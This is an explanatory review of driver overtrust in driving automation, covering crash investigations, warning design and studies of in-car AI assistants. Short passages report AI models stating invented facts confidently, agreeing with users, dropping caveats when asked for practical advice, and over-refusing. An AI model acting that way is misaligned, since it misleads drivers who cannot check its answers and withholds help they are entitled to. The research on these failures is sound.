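Rare failures are harder to notice. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched short driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a similar study where half of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers were right 80% of the time after watching for less than half a second.

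### Liu and Hiraoka's model of over-trust

Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, define over-trust as trusting the automation when it can't handle the current driving task. They divide over-trust into four types. Three match the bases of trust described earlier (purpose, process and performance). The fourth, foundation, concerns whether the system fits the laws of nature and the rules of the society in which it operates.

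| Type of over-trust | Example |
|---|---|
| Foundation | A driver in Japan expects a car designed for another country to follow Japanese traffic rules |
| Purpose | A driver expects adaptive cruise control to make an emergency stop |
| Process | A driver uses lane keeping where the lines are unclear, without knowing that the camera needs them |
| Performance | A driver expects automatic braking to work as well in glare or snow as in clear weather |

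Their model describes a loop. The driver learns from experience what to expect of the car, and these expectations form her mental model of it. She compares them with what the car does and adjusts her trust. How risky the situation feels depends on this trust, the hazards she perceives, and her opinion of her own skill. If it feels less risky than she is willing to accept, she behaves less carefully, and the loop starts again.

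The model has no equations, and Liu and Hiraoka did not test it in an experiment, but it helps explain why overtrust can last so long. Trust falls when the car does something unexpected. On an ordinary trip the car does what the driver expects, so nothing lowers her trust. Each uneventful trip can also make the next one feel safer.

Under Liu and Hiraoka's definition, a driver who trusts the car completely on an empty road is not overtrusting it until a stopped vehicle appears that the car can't detect. Lee and See's definition compares trust with the system's general capabilities, so by that definition the driver was already overtrusting the car on the empty road. Lee and See's definition is more useful for prevention, because there may be only seconds left by the time both of Liu and Hiraoka's conditions hold.

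Liu and Hiraoka note that the driver can't know in real time whether the car is about to reach a limit, and that the car can't observe the driver's trust. They propose that the car estimate trust from the driver's behaviour. For example, a camera in the footwell could detect that the driver's foot stays away from the brake as the car ahead slows down. But a tired or distracted driver might keep her foot in the same place without trusting the car at all, so the camera would be measuring readiness to brake, which may be more useful for safety than measuring trust.

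### Relying on silence and relying on control

Drivers can rely on a warning system to alert them to danger or on a Level 2 system to control the car, and relying on the Level 2 system is usually riskier. A driver who skips a glance because the blind spot light is off is still steering, while one who trusts Level 2 assistance has handed over steering and speed for minutes at a time. If the assistance fails, nobody is controlling the car until the driver takes over, and she may first have to work out what is happening.

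Song and Wolfe's first experiment gives some reason to think that attentive people do not rely much on a warning system's silence. When the experiment used beeps, a fifth of the clips contained a hazard but no beep. Drivers found those hazards about as quickly as they did in the part without any beeps. But they had nothing else to do, and they knew that every clip contained a hazard. Skitka's students, who were doing several tasks at once, missed far more of the events that their aid failed to flag. This is what we would expect if complacency depends on competition for attention.

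Some drivers confuse systems that only warn with systems that also brake. In a 2018 AAA study, according to AARP, 40% of respondents wrongly believed that their forward collision warning would also apply the brakes. A driver who believes this may hear the warning and wait for the car to brake. Many cars now have both functions, so the belief is wrong less often, but a driver who switches to an older car may still expect it to brake. The study also found that drivers wrongly thought blind spot monitoring could detect everything, including cyclists and pedestrians.

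In a 2021 survey by Aceable, also reported by AARP, 61% of respondents said their car's safety features made them comfortable enough to look away from the road briefly, and 58% said they relied on the car's sensors instead of checking around it for pedestrians. Aceable sells online driving courses, so it benefits if people think drivers are losing their skills. The answers are also self-reported, and almost every driver looks away briefly with or without sensors. The 58% figure is more worrying because those drivers said they had stopped making a safety check.

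Sellers and advertisers may share the blame. William Horrey of the AAA Foundation told AARP that when dealers hand over a car, they connect the buyer's phone and explain little else. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what these systems can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of them as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, which measured professional opinion rather than crashes.

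Even an experienced user who knows the system's limits can be wrong about whether it is on. The American football coach Kyle Shanahan had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years when he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. Carscoops reports that he had assumed the system was engaged and bent down to pick up his phone.

### Can fewer false alarms make drivers less safe?

Reducing false alarms is the obvious remedy for alert fatigue, but its effect on reliance depends on how designers do it. In the earlier example, raising the threshold increased misses from 1 to about 18 per million moments. The same reasoning that gave the value of a warning also gives the value of silence:

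*P*(danger | silence) = *b*(1 − *h*) / [*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Raising the threshold from low to high increases the share of silent moments that are dangerous from about 1 in 990,000 to about 1 in 56,000, or roughly 18 times. The driver is unlikely to find this out. She hears 99% fewer false alarms and will probably conclude that the system has improved, even though she now has less reason to depend on its silence.

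A better sensor does justify more trust. Some experts quoted by Carscoops worry that better automation can nevertheless be more dangerous, because drivers become more complacent. Whether it is depends on how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure:

uncaught failures = failures × share that the driver misses

Suppose an improvement cuts failures from ten to one over some distance, but the share the driver misses rises from 20% to 80%. Uncaught failures fall from 2 to 0.8, so the improved system is still safer. But if the driver originally missed only 1% of failures, uncaught failures rise from 0.1 to 0.8. A more reliable system is therefore less safe only if drivers were very good at catching failures to begin with. A nervous new owner may be that good, but the studies of Level 2 drivers make it doubtful that the average owner is.

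Song and Wolfe mention one simulator study in which false alarms seemed to protect drivers. *The Car That Cried Wolf* (Fu et al., 2019) compared collision avoidance systems that missed hazards, worked perfectly or were oversensitive. Drivers who had learned to ignore the oversensitive system were less affected when it failed to respond in a critical situation. The distinction between compliance and reliance predicts this result, provided that false alarms weaken both.

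Reducing overtrust would be a poor reason to tolerate false alarms. A system that detects 99% of dangers gives 99 true warnings for each miss, so a driver who ignores it gains something once and loses help 99 times. Even at a hit rate of 82%, there are between four and five true warnings for every miss. Ignoring the system helps overall only if the harm from relying on it during a miss is several times greater than the benefit of a true warning. That might be true for some distracted drivers, but it can hardly be a design goal. Song and Wolfe suggest, more modestly, that some scepticism is useful when drivers don't understand a system's limits.

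### Feeling alert and being ready

Drivers can become complacent without knowing it, which may keep them from correcting themselves. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study by George Nasser and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia, in which people travelled about six kilometres with or without automation and rated their own awareness of the situation. Those with automation rated their awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both predictable ones, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

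Nasser attributes this to drivers being "out of the loop", meaning that they pay less attention to what the automation is doing as their trust grows. Some drivers may instead have seen the hazard in time and waited for the car to deal with it. Reaction distance doesn't show whether a driver saw the hazard late or acted late. The high ratings fit either explanation. Drivers who don't have to steer may really have more time to look around, and mistake this for being ready to act.

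*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) gives stronger evidence that drivers can see a hazard and still fail to avoid it. On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a large garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

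These drivers seem to have expected the car to act, and by the time it was clear that it would not, they no longer had room to avoid a collision. This kind of complacency is a mistaken prediction, and a camera that checks only where the driver is looking can't detect it. The results come from one rare event staged on a closed track, where people may reasonably have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything. The 28% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road, but the study shows that drivers can watch the road without being ready to intervene.

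Complacency is a worse problem for drivers than for pilots, who were the subjects of much of the research on it. Ben Morrison, one of Nasser's co-authors, points out that a pilot may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take over, while a driver has seconds.

### Do warnings make people drive less carefully?

Reliance on warnings could also affect how people drive when no warning is sounding. Ashish Agarwal, Cenying Yang and Prabhudev Konana studied this with sensor data from 195,743 American cars, all sold by one manufacturer in 2018 and 2019. They used cars with no warning systems as the comparison group. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* and New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* give the main results.

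| Difference from cars without the systems | Blind spot detection only | Forward collision and lane departure warnings only |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding events per day | 9.34% fewer | 5.34% more |
| Hard braking events per day | 6.76% fewer | 5.65% more |
| Trend in speeding per extra month of use | 0.40% less | 0.32% more |
| Collisions | 19% fewer | 15% fewer |

Agarwal argues that urgent warnings trigger fast, automatic reactions. Drivers do not learn from these reactions but come to feel protected, so they take more risks. Blind spot detection gives them time to think, and they gradually become more careful. The researchers also predicted that women would be slower than men to take extra risks with the urgent warnings and quicker to learn from the informative ones, and the data matched both predictions.

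Another obvious explanation is that different kinds of people bought the cars. Forward collision and lane departure warnings were almost always sold together, and buyers who paid for both may have driven more on fast roads or chosen sportier versions. The researchers controlled for vehicle features and driver demographics, but they had only aggregated data on age, gender and income, and these controls don't measure how much a driver likes speed.

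The gap widened over time, which a fixed difference between buyers can't easily explain. But at 0.32% a month, a gap of 5.34% would take about 17 months to build up from zero. Either drivers adapted quickly at first and slowly afterwards, or part of the gap was there when they bought the cars.

The measures also leave room for doubt. The study counted drivers as speeding if they went more than one standard deviation above the average speed on that stretch of road, regardless of the legal limit. It counted braking as hard if the car slowed by more than 6 mph per second (about 0.27 g), roughly a third of the deceleration in Jones's emergency stop. Some of the extra braking may be drivers responding to collision warnings as intended, so more speeding is better evidence of compensation than more braking.

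Liu and Hiraoka's model draws on risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk at a level they accept. In its strictest form, the theory implies that drivers would cancel out the whole benefit of a warning by driving less carefully. The collision figures are evidence against this, although differences in who buys the systems could also affect them. Compensation alone also can't explain the effect of blind spot detection, because it predicts that drivers who feel protected will take more risks. Agarwal and colleagues need their second idea, about slower thinking, to explain the opposite result.

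Song and Wolfe cite a more direct sign of compensation from an on-road study by Zhu and colleagues. Drivers with forward collision warning tended to follow the car ahead at shorter distances, though they also responded faster when they got too close. Some compensation therefore seems likely, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit. Comparing the same drivers with the warnings on and off would separate compensation from buyer selection much better than comparing owners of different cars.

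### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In both cases, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

The first crash happened at night on a straight, lit motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The NTSB could reconstruct the driver's attention in unusual detail from the car's records.

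| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car alerted the driver to look at the road |
| About 12 | A clear line of sight to the stopped Honda began, 1,300 feet away |
| 8 | The car gave a second alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | The driver looked at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looked at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looked at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looked at the road |
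| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looked at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looked at the road |

At the second alert, the Ford was about 880 feet from the Honda. By Jones's formula, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.8 g needs about 400 feet to stop from that speed. The driver had enough time, but the alert concerned where he was looking and did not warn of a stopped car. He could satisfy it with a brief glance at the road. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, yet the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout the last five. It restarted its 5-second count whenever it detected his eyes on the road, even for 0.2 seconds.

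The driver's last three glances at the screen each lasted no more than 1.6 seconds, within NHTSA's 2-second guideline for in-car devices. But his glances at the road between them were too short for him to tell that the Honda was standing still. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, much as Nasser's participants gave themselves high ratings.

NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by directions to a charging station, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance. It found evidence that he understood BlueCruise and its limits, so ignorance doesn't explain his behaviour. But NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without monitoring it properly, or where it isn't designed to work, so anyone who looks away for too long with BlueCruise on meets the definition. The records clearly show that he was inattentive, but they can't show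 that he would have watched the road if he had been steering himself, since people also crash while reading directions in ordinary cars.

The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, is weaker evidence of overreliance because alcohol and speed were also involved. NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit, and she was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The monitoring system recorded her eyes as facing the windscreen for the last five seconds, but its camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators sat another person in the same position in a similar car, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. They never interviewed the driver and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from how she seemed to be using the phone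 and from an alert 26 seconds before the crash.

Both crashes also show the risk of accepting missed detections to avoid false alarms. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped vehicles, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The Michigan researchers had recommended a similar change to collision warnings for a similar reason. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, and drivers would be unlikely to discover it because cars rarely stand still in motorway lanes. Automatic braking was a separate system that could in principle respond, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to do so reliably at such speeds at night.

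Ford replied that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by the Texas station KVIA. That is compatible with NTSB's conclusions, because the system mostly worked as Ford designed it, and the design depended on drivers watching the road. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into BlueCruise after the crashes.

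Two crashes are too few to give a good estimate of how often this happens. Drivers have covered more than a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The number of crashes is less certain, because Ford may not have heard about all of them. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the other a month later from the NTSB.

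### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The best-known early case was a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to respond to a truck crossing its path. During 37 minutes with Autopilot active, the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Downes reports that Nasser thought the driver did not fully understand the system's limits, and Liu and Hiraoka also infer that he overtrusted it. In a later crash in Mountain View, California, NTSB found that the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In every Level 2 crash it had investigated before the BlueCruise cases, NTSB also found inattention that it attributed to overreliance. However, NTSB selects the crashes it investigates, and it never examines the many trips on which a driver took over in time.

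NHTSA examined a much larger set of crashes in its Autopilot investigation, which it closed in April 2024. It found a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen their attention reminders. Immediately after closing the investigation, NHTSA opened a second one into whether the recall was enough.

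Attention has since moved to Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The name is an improvement on plain "Full Self-Driving", but some owners use the system to make up for their own limitations. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old owner who struggles to see at night and credits her Tesla with saving a pedestrian. She may be right, but a driver who can't see the road well is unlikely to notice when the car makes a mistake, and Level 2 assistance depends on the driver noticing.

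Some crashes that drivers blame on automation don't involve overreliance. In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that, according to the NTSB, he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the car's records, investigators might well have counted this as another case of overreliance.

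As of July 2026, NHTSA had two broader open investigations of the self-driving feature. One concerned 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using it. The other, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take control. A driver in these conditions relies on the car to drive and takes the lack of an alert to mean that it is driving safely, and may have no sign that the control or the alert has failed until the obstacle is visible through the windscreen.

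## Do drivers follow wrong advice from an AI assistant?

In the clearest experiment, about four in five drivers obeyed a spoken instruction from a simulated navigation device to make an illegal turn. There seem to be no published experiments in which an assistant based on a language model gave drivers deliberately wrong advice. The evidence on these assistants is indirect, and comes from tests that did not use wrong advice and from research on AI advice outside cars.

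### What the assistants advise on

Google's Gemini, a general-purpose AI assistant, spread quickly into cars during 2026. Google released it in June for cars that run Android Automotive, an operating system built into the car (Ubergizmo, *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive*, 2026). In October, Google added personalized help to Android Auto, which runs from the driver's phone (Diaz, *Gemini's Personal Intelligence buckles up for Android Auto drivers*, 2026). Cars with Google's software built in were due to get the same feature in the following months (Bonifacic, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, 2026). Gemini reached Apple CarPlay in November (Hall, *Apple CarPlay finally gets Gemini in a long-awaited update*, 2026).

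*DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla and Renault among the carmakers adding large AI models to their own assistants, and mentions work at General Motors and Volkswagen on uses that include diagnosing vehicle faults. Such assistants mostly answer questions and make suggestions on many subjects, including routes.

Research prototypes also watch the road or the driver and speak without being asked. Some point out hazards, and others suggest a rest, as Inoshita's messages do. The assistant in *ProVoice* (2026), tested in a virtual-reality simulator, offers a new route.

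Drivers can ask a general assistant for driving advice, so the distinction between products and prototypes matters less than it seems. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) studied a language-model agent that stayed silent until the driver addressed it. Drivers asked it for driving guidance 19 times, including once about whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead, and asked 10 questions about driving rules and social norms.

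### Why advice is harder to check than a beep

A beep prompts the driver to look, and the driver can often see whether it was right. An AI assistant's advice also gives a cause and an action, so the driver can act on it without looking. For example, an assistant might tell a driver that a rattle is a loose heat shield and that it is safe to drive home. She can't inspect the car at 60 mph, and the answer would sound just as fluent if the real cause were a loose wheel. She could check a navigation instruction against a road sign, but she would have no similar way to check a claim about an unfamiliar traffic law.

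Small changes in wording can also change what drivers think they are allowed to do. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) compares "please look ahead" with "you can continue reading", which imply different duties for the driver. A language model that rephrases its messages each time may change the permission or certainty they convey without anyone intending it.

The same voice may also give directions, hazard warnings and requests to take the wheel. A driver who has had good restaurant tips from that voice might trust its advice on overtaking, which would be another case of low functional specificity. Feng treats this as a possibility to investigate, not an established effect.

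Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads this way. In an experiment described in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), 232 people watched simulated videos of an automated car that explained its actions, sometimes wrongly. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the wrong explanations lowered ratings of the car's driving ability even though the driving was identical. But the viewers were like passengers with nothing to do, and the result doesn't show that good explanations would make people trust bad driving.

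### A list of 129 ways to fail

DriveSafe is a taxonomy of 129 risks posed by driving assistants based on language models. Kumar and colleagues sort the risks by domain (technical, business, societal or ethical), then by category and failure mode. A few directly concern overtrust or distraction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Risk in DriveSafe | Hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False certainty in edge cases | Overtrust | A definite answer about a junction with unusual rules |
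| No confidence indication | Overtrust | A guess that sounds the same as a well-supported answer |
| Lack of clarifying questions | Overtrust | Advice about "the warning light" when two are lit |
| Information overload | Distraction | Five reasons for a change of route |
| Interactions that need too much attention | Distraction | A long exchange on a busy roundabout |
| Latency under load | Both | "Turn left" just after the turning |

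Kumar and colleagues based the list on regulations and safety principles, including Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and on earlier research into legal risks. Experts in automated driving and human–machine interaction then reviewed the list. It therefore covers failures that specialists consider possible, but does not include estimates of how often each happens or how much harm it does.

To test the list, Kumar and colleagues wrote a driving scenario and an unsafe request for each risk and gave them to six language models. A model passed if it refused or steered the user towards something safer. Two reviewers judged every response and discussed their disagreements. The share of requests refused ranged from 19% (DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Small) to 58% (Gemma2-9B) for technical risks, and from zero (GPT-4o-Mini) to 86% (Claude 3 Haiku) for societal risks.

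These percentages may be based on very few requests. Almost all of them are consistent with groups of 31, 12, 7 and 10 requests, which would total 60 instead of 129. The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

A more basic problem is that refusal is a poor test of overtrust. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still give confident, wrong answers to ordinary questions, which drivers probably ask most. A count of refusals also can't measure delay or information overload. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, although DriveSafe lists false refusal as a risk. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence about how drivers behave.

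### Tests with drivers

In *Visionary Co-Driver*, Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a head-up display, which shows information in the driver's view of the road, to draw attention to roadside pedestrians. Vision software turns each pedestrian's position and movement into text, and the system uses a language model (GPT-3.5) to identify who might be a risk. The display outlines those people in yellow. Each outline shrinks to a small triangle once an eye tracker detects that the driver has looked at it.

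The researchers recruited 41 drivers and got usable data from 36, who were 22 years old on average and drove only about 400 km a year. They watched video clips in a mock cockpit and answered questions about the risks in the scene when each clip went blank at a chosen moment. They were right about pedestrians 67% of the time with the AI display, compared with 60% when the display marked only threatening vehicles and 55% when it marked nothing. Accuracy across all objects was almost the same with each display, at 60% or 61%.

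Xiang and colleagues also asked about workload, which averaged 10.2 with the basic display, 9.9 with the AI display and 6.1 with the one that marked only vehicles. They describe these differences as not significant, but the test they report (*p* = 0.02) suggests that the type of display affected workload and that the simpler warnings made the task easiest.

The AI's pedestrian-detection software found only 57.5% of the pedestrians in a standard set of videos, though many of those it missed were far away. Two experienced drivers rated the system's judgements at 3.07 on a scale from 1 (far too cautious) to 7 (far too relaxed), so on average it marked slightly too many people. But an average near the middle can hide errors in both directions. The study did not vary the errors or report whether drivers overlooked pedestrians the display had failed to mark, which would be a sign of overreliance.

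Slow processing is another obstacle. The first version needed 16.8 seconds to process two seconds of video. Xiang and colleagues estimate that newer components would cut this to 2.3 seconds, although the times they list add up to 2.0 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 90 to 100 feet in 2.0 to 2.3 seconds.

In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 40 participants ride around a closed track for about 50 minutes in a Level 3 prototype, a car that drives itself without constant supervision but may ask the person to take over. Near the end, 25 of them talked for two minutes with Zoe, a voice agent based on GPT-4, which asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

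Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive and twice near the end. Those who talked to Zoe became less sleepy, while the others became sleepier, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. But the last rating came within minutes of the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. The comparison group sat in silence, so a radio programme might have worked as well. The car prompted everyone to take over on the final lap, but the paper includes no analysis of how well they did it, so it is unclear whether feeling more awake made them readier to drive.

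The researchers did not make Zoe give wrong advice, and Zoe mostly asked questions, so there was little advice to follow. In interviews, one participant worried that drivers asked to describe their surroundings might take their eyes off the road. Another participant touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed on realizing that it was not a request to take over. That mistake was harmless, but mistaking a real takeover request for small talk might not be.

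The best evidence on distraction in ordinary driving comes from *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026). This on-road study compared conversations with Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's Gemini, with hands-free phone calls, visual route guidance and a hard memory task. The researchers concluded that Gemini Live was about as demanding as a hands-free call. In some results, drivers spent more total time with their eyes off the road, but the researchers considered this less important because drivers glanced at the device briefly and looked at the road for longer in between. Two of the five researchers worked for Google.

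That finding is more relevant to drivers than those in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026), which describes tests of car assistants with 30 and 21 people in stationary vehicles, where inattention has no consequences. But an undemanding conversation can still mislead drivers. If an assistant takes little effort to use, they may also put little effort into judging its answers.

### When navigation advice is wrong

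*Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, summarizes the illegal-turn experiment by Kellie Kennedy and James Bliss. Drivers in a simulator heard five correct directions from a navigation aid. The sixth direction was to turn left where a clear sign prohibited it, and 79.5% of the drivers turned. Of those who turned, 72.7% said they did so because of the device, or about 58% of all the drivers.

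Kennedy's (2012) thesis, *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that 59 of 76 participants (77.6%) failed to notice the sign. That is close to the share who turned, so most of those who turned probably never noticed the sign, rather than seeing it and choosing to trust the device instead. This combines the two kinds of automation bias, since the drivers missed the evidence against the wrong advice and therefore followed it.

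Drivers had reason to trust the device. After five correct directions and no wrong ones, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the next is correct. Their mistake was not checking for a sign, which would have taken a glance.

The 79.5% figure may be higher than it would be on a real road. The participants' task was to follow directions, and a wrong turn in a simulator carries no risk of a fine or a real crash. The thesis experiment varied traffic density, not whether drivers had a device, so it does not show how many would have missed the sign without one.

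A second simulator study had similar results. Large and Burnett (2014), in *The effect of different navigation voices on trust and attention*, gave drivers the same spoken directions in either a voice that people in an earlier survey had found trustworthy or one they had found less so. After most of an hour's driving, the device told them to turn right where the road signs pointed left. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Trustworthy Is The Voice of Your GPS?*, eight of the drivers who followed the device said they had not seen the sign, although the researchers had placed it directly in front of them.

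Drivers who heard the trustworthy voice were more confident when they followed the device, and those who heard the other voice were more confident when they ignored it. These results concern confidence, not how many drivers went the wrong way, but they suggest that a pleasant voice can raise trust even when the advice is no better.

Drivers adjust when they find out that advice was wrong. *Driver Reaction to Unreliable Traffic Information* summarizes two experiments in which Seattle drivers, 48 in the first and 24 in the second, chose routes through a simulated city using traffic reports. The reports were always accurate at first. Later, they were accurate 77% of the time in the first experiment and 71% or 43% of the time in the second. Drivers' trust fell after wrong reports and recovered after correct ones, though not always completely. At 71% accuracy, it fell only slightly.

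This learning depends on feedback. A driver who is told the road is clear and then meets a traffic jam knows at once that the report was wrong. The driver with the rattle may not find out for weeks, and a driver who gets away with an illegal turn may never find out. Trust in advice about faults and laws could therefore stay too high for much longer than trust in traffic reports.

Telling people how reliable a device is may not make up for missing feedback. Kennedy and colleagues told 41 students that a navigation aid was 75% reliable on one drive and 95% reliable on another. The stated reliability made no significant difference to the students' speed, time, distance or success. But this is weak evidence about wrong advice, because the students had studied the route beforehand and the one direction that departed from it still led to the destination. The researchers also did not separately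 measure whether students followed that direction.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with the setup closest to a modern AI assistant. In the first study, 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the car suggested a direction and explained why, and about 30% of the suggestions were wrong. People made fewer mistakes when the explanation was a sentence than when it was a decision tree or a picture with highlighted areas.

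That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and trained participants to spot the flawed ones. For example, any mention of the weather meant that the suggestion was wrong, but a real language model's mistakes have no such telltale sign. Participants also did not have to steer while they thought about the answer.

Drivers have followed wrong directions outside the simulator. Kennedy and colleagues mention Fairbanks airport in Alaska, where so many drivers ignored signs and a gate to follow an Apple Maps route across the main runway that the airport had to barricade the access road. SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes cars and delivery trucks that repeatedly get stuck on a steep hiking trail in Herisau, Switzerland. Because drivers who ignore wrong directions don't make the news, these cases don't show how common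 the behaviour is.

### Evidence from AI advice outside cars

Research on language models suggests that their mistakes will be harder to catch than those of a navigation device. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), argues that people mistake fluent, confident language for a sign of reliability. Models often state invented facts in the same tone as true ones. They also tend to agree with users, which discourages users from questioning their own views.

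The way a request is framed can also affect whether an AI model points out the limits of the evidence. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models business statistics that could not establish cause and effect. The models pointed out this limit in 92% to 100% of answers when the request was framed as academic analysis, but in only 7% to 18% when it was framed as a request for practical advice. A short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases.

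Drivers nearly always ask practical questions, so they may get the answers with the fewest caveats. A driver who has to ask a second question to hear the doubts may already have acted. Okumura tested only one narrow kind of caution and no human users, so the study shows how the models word their advice but not whether people follow it.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) measured professional pilots' choices with and without AI support. In one scenario, the AI system recommended landing at Hanover despite heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who received a recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of eight who had no AI support. With two other forms of AI support, the numbers were four and three. The groups were tiny, and the airline also preferred Hanover, but the result suggests that expertise is not enough to protect people from following wrong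 advice.

People are harder to mislead when they already have their own answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams who answered questions with help from several AI systems. When the systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up in just over 10% of cases. But when one AI system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. If drivers behave similarly, an assistant may do the most harm by agreeing with what they already want to do, such as overtaking or driving on while tired.

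### Does this apply to a driver with seconds to act?

Time pressure should make overreliance worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people tend to accept a model's answer when checking it would take more time or attention than they have. A driver has little of either and can't safely open another app to compare answers. A driver also hears spoken advice only once, while someone at a desk can reread a written answer.

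However, a driver can see the road, while someone who asks a chatbot about a legal case may have no independent evidence. Drivers also risk injury if they follow bad advice, so they have a stronger reason to check it than a student in a laboratory study. Spoken advice, whether right or wrong, comes too late to matter in the last seconds before a collision.

The research from outside cars therefore probably applies best to slower decisions, such as whether to keep driving with a warning light on, when to rest or which road to take. The driver has minutes to make these decisions but often has no better source of information than the assistant. She can also stop to check, but has little reason to if the assistant sounds certain.

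Overtaking is a harder case. The driver asks in advance, so there is time for an answer, but she must act within seconds of hearing it. If the assistant wrongly says yes, she can still avoid a crash by looking for oncoming traffic. But more than three-quarters of Kennedy's participants did not notice the evidence in front of them.

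## Can better-timed warnings reduce alert fatigue?

Many needless warnings are about a danger the driver has already seen, or one that will be gone a second later. In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) attribute superfluous alerts to systems that don't account for what the driver already knows. Changing when the system warns, and how strongly, might fix this problem, but a better road sensor can't. Designers have three main methods, each of which can make some useful warnings late.

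| Method | What it removes | What it may delay |
|---|---|---|
| Graded warnings that start mild and escalate | Loud alarms for minor conflicts | The driver's response, if the driver has learned to ignore the mild stage |
| Suppression when the driver is looking or braking | Warnings about dangers the driver has seen | Warnings to a driver who is looking but has not noticed |
| Waiting for more evidence | Alarms about conflicts that resolve themselves | True warnings as well as false ones |

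### Graded warnings

A graded warning grows stronger with the threat, so it can start early without sounding like an emergency. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction*, compared it with a single-stage warning that comes on only in severe cases. Forty drivers in a simulator followed another car for three 15-minute drives while using a speech-based email system. The car ahead braked 21 times. Half the drivers got a graded warning every time, either a sound of about 54 decibels for slight braking and 74 for hard braking, or a seat vibration that varied the same way. The other half got only three warnings, all at full strength, and two were needless.

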